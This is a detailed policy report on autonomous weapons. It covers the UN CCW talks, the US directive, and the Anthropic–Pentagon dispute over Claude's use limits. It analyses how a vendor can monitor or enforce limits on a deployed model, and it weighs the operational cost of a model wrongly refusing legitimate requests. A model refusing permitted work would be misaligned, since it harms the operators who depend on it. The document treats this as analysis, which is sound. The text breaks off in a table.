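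It is also unclear how long a choice of target remains valid. During the last week, the group discussed a proposal to require attackers to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel objected that the important question was who chose the target, and China said the requirement would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous. Britain suggested replacing the moment of engagement with its circumstances, but Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances in advance, only anticipate them.

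The dispute matters when a swarm is sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The tanks are then no longer in one place, which is what made them a group in Norway's example. But the attackers did determine the group, so the swarm could still fall outside the definition under in den Bosch's explanation, even while its software searches the area for each tank.

### Prohibitions and predictability

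The December draft contained three main prohibitions on use. States may not use LAWS that can't comply with IHL at all, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. They may not use LAWS whose effects they can't anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. And they may not direct LAWS at civilians or civilian objects.

These prohibitions largely restate existing law, and two of them would rarely change what a commander does. The one about anticipating and limiting effects is more useful because compliance depends on the circumstances. The same patrol drone might comply over evacuated land but break the rule over villages. The ICRC considered keeping this prohibition essential, and the September report retains prohibitions alongside its control measures.

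Delegates also argued about how predictable a weapon must be. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted the text to call for adequate predictability, and Britain wanted it to call for "sufficiently" predictable systems. Some qualifier is sensible, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. But without a figure or a test, an army could decide for itself that its drone is predictable enough. Ukraine, which has more experience of these weapons than most countries, supported testing them in simulations that reproduce the conditions of use.

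Britain also explained that engineers call an AI system "traceable" if investigators can reconstruct the data and reasoning behind its output. This differs from the philosophers' tracing condition, because investigators with a perfect log might learn why the software chose a vehicle even though no officer had understood beforehand that it could.

The December draft required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood what LAWS could and couldn't do. In den Bosch later weakened this to require only that the weapons' capabilities and limits "can be understood". He told delegates on 3 September that he made the change because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands anything (United Nations transcript). His point about the wording is fair, but an officer could now meet the requirement without reading the manual, as long as the manual is clear.

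By the final week, the draft also no longer mentioned the number of strikes. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for the reference to be restored. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making the control measures optional. The ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or duration and in several cases required only that the user be able to impose a limit.

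### What the text leaves out

On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that can't comply with IHL. The December version would have let states keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, and required them to destroy those weapons too once they no longer needed them. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of these weapons reaching the wrong hands.

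WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, had warned after the March session against getting caught up in deleting paragraphs to reach consensus. This deletion leaves a large gap, because rules on use alone wouldn't stop a country from building or selling a drone that it could never lawfully launch.

The limit to military objects had already disappeared from the draft in July. The ICRC wanted the group to restore it in a stricter form, allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Without that limit, the general law applies, and a commander may also send the patrol drone to attack buses or warehouses the enemy is using at the time.

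Neither the rolling text of December 2025 nor the September report contains a ban on targeting people. The ICRC proposed banning LAWS that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion repeats the language of the treaty against anti-personnel mines. It would cover a drone that attacks anyone who walks into an area, even if its software has no detailed profile of what a soldier looks like.

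The ICRC is concerned about the danger to people who are surrendering or wounded, and it also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a stored description of a person can't establish that these conditions are met. Criminals and armed groups might also acquire or modify the weapons. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban.

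The ICRC nevertheless said in August that the draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the final report, but said that it didn't fully reflect the group's progress. Austria was harsher, calling the result "quite below our expectations" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that important paragraphs had been cut and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, though it also called the agreement "no minor feat".

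### How governments read the same words

Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and don't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use (United Nations transcript). Turkey interprets "must" in the text as describing only the obligations that each state already has. Turkey hasn't joined the First Additional Protocol, so it doesn't accept that the paragraph on legal reviews imposes the protocol's duty to review new weapons.

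Turkey also said the rule on mission changes allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has approved. It didn't say whether self-protection includes firing back.

Much of this is compatible with the view of the ICRC, which also derives the need for control over effects from existing law and doesn't demand constant supervision. They differ over how much that law already requires. The ICRC considers limits on targets, area and time part of the minimum for any autonomous weapon. Turkey accepts the text only as a "technical reference" and opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement.

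Russia goes further, and told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves (United Nations transcript). Under that approach, one army could limit the patrol drone to half an hour over evacuated land while another let it hunt trucks over villages all afternoon, and both could say the drone was under human control.

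## What limits do governments and AI companies set for themselves?

Governments and AI companies have set themselves few firm limits on autonomous weapons. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, allows these weapons after testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. It does not require a person to approve each strike. International pledges are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed the latest one. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let it use the Claude model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits. Two courts have disagreed about whether the blacklisting was lawful.

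### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, though people often describe it as doing one or the other. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase dates from the first version in 2012, and the Arms Control Association points out that the revision still doesn't explain what level is appropriate. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate. They interpreted the phrase to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to use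 a weapon, but need not control it by hand. An officer who makes those decisions at launch may therefore exercise enough judgment without approving each strike.

The directive's testing rules are worded more strictly. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, and the armed forces must write training and procedures for it. These steps must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

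Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy must approve both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
| --- | --- |
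| Drone that attacks only targets an operator selected, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship that fires by itself at incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No, since 2023 |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon that selects people | Yes |

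The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review, but the Pentagon may build and use it if the officials approve.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. Laws passed in 2023 and 2024 also require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves. The Pentagon tells the public much less; in 2023, a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any weapon was under review.

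The directive applies only to the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the United States would lose exclusive control over any autonomous weapons that left the country.

### The 2026 rewrite

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Officials presented the 2023 version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense, but the next version could change more. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which also argues that the definition of an autonomous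 weapon should cover the whole chain of software from detection to strike.

A week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if it shortened testing or left operators less room for judgment. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The Pentagon is pressing ahead with the organisation that would use the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planners now have deadlines for this work.

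### Britain, China and Ukraine

Britain's policy sounds stricter than the American one. Its Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", and ministers have told Parliament that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. How much that statement rules out depends on what they mean by "fully autonomous". An older British definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent", which no drone in use today can do. The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns, however, already meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2024 the ministry issued more detailed rules for AI, which require each part of the armed forces to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

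China has published principles but no equivalent of the American directive. In a 2021 position paper, it urged governments to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. At the UN, it has favoured banning only a narrow class of weapons that people could not stop once activated. Outsiders can hardly check these statements against practice, because they see Chinese drones at parades, at trade shows and on state television but learn very little about how military units would use them.

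Ukraine has published less about its rules than Britain has, but the war makes its practice far easier to observe. Officers and manufacturers talk to researchers, and reporters visit the units. Most of this evidence fits the usual official account that people choose the targets. But the disputed "Terminator" trial of 2024 and the tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea suggest that Ukraine treats human approval as normal practice rather than a fixed limit.

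### Voluntary pledges

In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to spread its approach to other countries. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but Russia, China and India had not.

Governments that endorse the declaration agree to carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and train staff to recognise automation bias. They also agree to build in ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration does not ban any weapon or provide for inspections. An early draft included a promise to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

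The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The summits produced broader texts, which drew less and less support from the major powers.

| Summit | Text | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, including the United States but not China |
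| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

Russia took no part in the first two summits. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments see the need for limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free. That reasonably explains caution about a binding treaty, but it explains less well why so many governments did not sign an unenforceable text.

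### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next. Anthropic's terms for military customers already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic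 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use in lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and wrote in February that they might prove critical to national defence.

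Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, later said that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to phone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless in a fast-moving fight. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the limits.

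The promise to use AI only lawfully does not rule out autonomous weapons. No American law bans them, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, so a weapon that kills without anyone approving the strike could be a "lawful use". Michael is one of the officials who approve such weapons before development.

Anthropic's limit probably had little immediate military effect, because a large language model such as Claude would be an odd choice for recognising targets on board a small attack drone. The limit would matter more if the Pentagon wanted a language model to direct many drones or pass targets to them without a person in between.

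### The blacklisting and the courts

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treating the company as essential to national security, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formally signed the designation on 3 March. Yet the next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

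Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck it down, 27 August | Upheld it 2–1, 25 September |
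| Next step | Government says it will appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. By then, government lawyers had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door, leaving the argument that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

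The appeals court in Washington found no retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, considered it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the same judges had been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

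The Washington designation therefore still stands. The request for a rehearing was pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

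A win may come too late for Anthropic to regain its Pentagon business. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Other parts of the government had meanwhile begun working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, for cyber defence.

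### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It had removed its general prohibition on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. For this deal, it set limits that sound like Anthropic's, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower. It forbids the Pentagon to have the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. There may be few such cases, since Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment. OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so later changes to the directive would not weaken the contract's limits. That would preserve the directive's 2023 testing requirements, but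 the 2023 text does not ban autonomous weapons.

The surveillance clause has drawn similar doubts. It prohibits "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract really excluded spy agencies such as the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

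Google once had the clearest rule of the large companies. After its staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google's current principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out any type of weapon. Outsiders cannot easily judge Google's terms for classified work, because when Biddle wrote in September, the government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks but not the other companies' equivalents.

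### Can a company enforce its limits?

A company that runs its model on its own computers can read requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. Anthropic could do none of this on the Pentagon's classified systems. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was undisputed that the company only supplied the model. It could not see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitor scored the requests for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

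This weakens both sides' arguments. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but it could not have done so. It also could not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in an autonomous weapon, and could only have sued for breach of contract if it found out.

AI companies can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs. But the model has only the information the user gives it. If someone asks it to rank 20 vehicles by how closely they match a description, it has no way to determine whether the ranking will go to an analyst or straight to a drone.

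Refusals also create the problem that worried Katsas. A model that wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 would typically refuse about five in an operation with 5,000 requests, and would almost certainly refuse at least one. Five unwritten summaries would be a nuisance, but a single refusal in software that warns of incoming missiles could be fatal. The Pentagon tests each model before approving it and can look for such failures, but it can't try every request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) cites documents released to The Intercept that show the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

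OpenAI believes its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and keeps employees with security clearances involved. The cloud requirement places some limit on using the models to control drones, since a jammed drone can't reach a distant data centre. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets before the drones take off.

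Employees with security clearances can help catch forbidden uses if they see enough of the requests. If they check a random 1% of requests and a forbidden project involves 20 requests, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. Software that flags suspicious requests would improve that chance. But an employee who finds a forbidden use may not be allowed to tell anyone outside.

Trump's June order makes enforcement harder still. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that troops depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If a company discovered a forbidden use, it might therefore need the customer's permission to tighten its filters. The order also provides for ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

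### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth has a point that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A military that relied on several suppliers, each with its own rules, would also find it hard to plan. And a company can change its rules, as Google did.

Anthropic declined to sell its product for a purpose it thought the product was unfit for, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. That is not the same as trying to run the armed forces. Developers often know a model's weaknesses better than its users do. The Pentagon would want to know if a manufacturer thought an engine was unsafe above a certain temperature, and the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires should take similar warnings about AI into account. This argument is weaker for surveillance, which Anthropic objected to as much over rights as over reliability.

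A refusal by one company also has little effect while others will do the work, and OpenAI's deal shows how quickly the Pentagon could find a replacement. But the refusal forced a public argument about uses that officials had been negotiating in private. I think that is a good reason to protect a company's right to refuse, even though its contract terms are a poor substitute for a law.

Congress could write limits that apply to every supplier, cover the CIA as well as the Pentagon, and stay in force even if a defense secretary rewrites the Pentagon's directive. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

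## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons, and could one be verified?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because the UN talks decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. Willing countries could write a treaty outside these talks, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, though several of the main military powers would probably stay out. Inspectors could not verify a treaty by counting weapons, because autonomy can be a software setting. Attack records and wreckage would give them a fair chance of exposing widespread cheating, but a poor chance of proving any individual violation.

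### Twelve years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for their use, and governments should consider the risk of terrorists getting them and avoid hampering peaceful uses of the technology. The principles set no limits on what a weapon may attack, where or for how long, which helps explain why every major military power could accept them.

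An attempt to go further failed at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia and other opponents had kept the experts from submitting a report on their work, and the conference gave them only ten more days of meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) quoted the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, warning that technology "risks overtaking our deliberations".

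In November 2023 the parties gave the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. They did not give it a mandate to negotiate, which Stop Killer Robots complained about in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The meeting had already lost more than a day because Russia blocked its rules of procedure.

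Support for negotiations grew as the group worked on its draft, known as the rolling text. In a November 2025 paper published by the United Nations (2025), 42 parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, more than 70 states had agreed, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted that the final text no longer called for autonomous weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next, but it did not recommend negotiations.

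### Two plans for a protocol

The newest of the CCW's five protocols dates from 2003. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a sixth, on autonomous weapons. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the discussion at the Review Conference, proposed a slower plan on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Both plans would have committed governments to drafting binding law, but each country could still have decided whether to join the protocol.

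### The quarrel over observers

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day in a dispute over when observers could speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. At two smaller CCW meetings the week before, Russia had demanded that all observers speak in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and that the slot end if any country objected to what they said. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

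Ireland called the Russian conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to them, so the dispute was not simply between supporters and opponents of a treaty. It took up time in a conference that had only five days.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Delegates then bargained over the wording in private until early Saturday morning. The most detailed public account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold clearly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways, but the successive drafts show how the supporters lost ground.

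| Time | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
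| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 version because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

Jurist, citing the conference's draft final document, reports that the GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

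The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement".

The Swiss have a point. In 2021 the parties told the group to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. An open-ended mandate can also lead to binding law. In 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without deciding its legal form, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol.

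But in 2003 the major powers were willing to accept that result. This time opponents can stop a binding text by refusing to agree on its content, refusing to recommend a protocol, or blocking the protocol when the parties meet to adopt it. If they do any of these, the two years may produce only guidelines, or nothing.

### Why the United States and Russia object

Both governments argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also said autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations transcript.

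The United States prefers voluntary measures. In September it asked for several more years of work, with small groups on specific legal and technical questions, and for voluntary exchanges about how each country follows the law. In March it had rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

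Pakistan gave a good reply to the argument from existing law. It said governments should ask whether the proposed safeguards can deal with today's problems, not whether the law already contains the same words. Governments that agree on the general rules can still disagree about how long a drone may search for targets on its own, and a treaty could settle that.

The legal argument is probably not the whole explanation. The Arms Control Association points out that both countries have ambitious plans for autonomous weapons and are reluctant to accept limits on using them. Russia already appears to be testing such weapons in Ukraine, and the Pentagon has asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones.

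They have a reason to block a protocol they could simply decline to join: a treaty can put pressure on countries outside it. American allies might refuse to take part in operations with banned weapons, and manufacturers might find it harder to get parts or loans.

### China's narrow ban

China says it supports new rules, but it would ban very few weapons. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

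- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns by itself and can develop abilities that people did not expect.

China has since called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and contrasted them with "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time.

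This ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, even if the weapon chose its targets freely. It probably wouldn't cover the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia either, because the drone's software reportedly searched for particular types of object, although nobody could have called it off. Even a landmine would fall outside the ban, because it lacks one of the five required features, the ability to learn.

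Few armies would want a weapon that had all five, since it could turn on their own troops. Such a weapon would already be illegal, because the law forbids indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support a ban while giving up little militarily. In September it called only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, so it could still side with either camp.

### India and Turkey

India wants the talks to stay in the CCW and to continue for as long as they need. It told the September meeting that countries face different "security realities", and that rules should neither stigmatise new technology nor hinder legitimate research. It would like governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements and the 2019 principles at home. This position is somewhat softer than in November 2023, when India was one of five countries to vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons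 in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

Turkey abstained in that vote, and in September it opposed using the GGE's report as a step towards a binding agreement. Its stated reasons are legal, but it also exports armed drones to dozens of countries, so it could lose sales if a treaty restricted transfers.

### The Europeans and the supporters of a protocol

European governments mostly favour negotiations, but they disagree about how hard to push for them. Austria and Ireland wanted a protocol and ruled out further talks without a negotiating mandate. France said it could support negotiations but would work with everyone on a consensus mandate. Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument". Britain did not call for a treaty and put more weight on preserving the agreement reached in September.

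Norway and Switzerland wanted binding rules but were open to combining them with voluntary ones. The compromise draft that appeared on a Friday night in November, with its "binding and non-binding elements", was close to that position, so it was less of a retreat for them than for Austria. The removal of the prohibitions and restrictions from the mandate was a bigger setback for them than the draft's compromise.

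Support for negotiations extends well beyond Europe. Algeria spoke for the African parties in September, and Brazil for a group of 47 states. The Philippines said that the great military powers should not be the main decision-makers.

Singapore made the best argument for waiting, which is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. But this argument lets those countries decide when a treaty is no longer premature. Meanwhile they continue to buy the weapons, which makes them less likely to accept limits later.

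### What the numbers mean

Several different counts of support are in circulation, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Count | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | Parties to the CCW, any of which can block a decision |
| 66 | CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, as of August 2026 |
| 98 | States that campaigners recorded during the Review Conference as backing a binding instrument or open to one |
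| 130 | Countries that campaigners' researchers list as supporting a treaty |
| 163 | Votes for an October 2026 resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee |

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes some softer support than its title suggests, since Jurist describes the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The CCW does not decide by majority, so these states could not adopt a protocol by outvoting the others, even if all 98 are CCW parties and would vote for it, which would put them well above two-thirds of the 128 parties (86).

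The vote on 29 October was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so a country could vote in favour without wanting a treaty. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. All but North Korea are CCW parties, and any one of those four could have blocked any agreement at the Review Conference.

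The total has hardly changed since November 2023, when 164 countries voted for the committee's first resolution on the subject, which was mainly a request for a report from the UN Secretary-General. Many of the same governments have now endorsed a much stronger request. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the latest.

### How one country can block the rest

If each of the 128 CCW parties were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments don't decide independently, and small countries rarely block an agreement alone, but the calculation shows why drafters remove anything a party might object to.

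Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into a requirement. A country can therefore use its consent on one matter, such as the agenda, to win concessions on another.

Consensus also has advantages. It keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, and any rules they accepted would apply to most of the world's military drones. Supporters of strong rules can also use it to block weak ones. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted only some cluster munitions. About 50 countries rejected it, partly because it would have been weaker than the ban many of them had already joined.

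Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That would allow negotiations to be held despite an objection, but the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so Russia could insist on consensus again.

### Treaties without the major powers

The ban on anti-personnel landmines began with a similar failure in 1996, when the CCW parties agreed to restrict these mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW, which they adopted in September 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway in November to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons.

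| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munition treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
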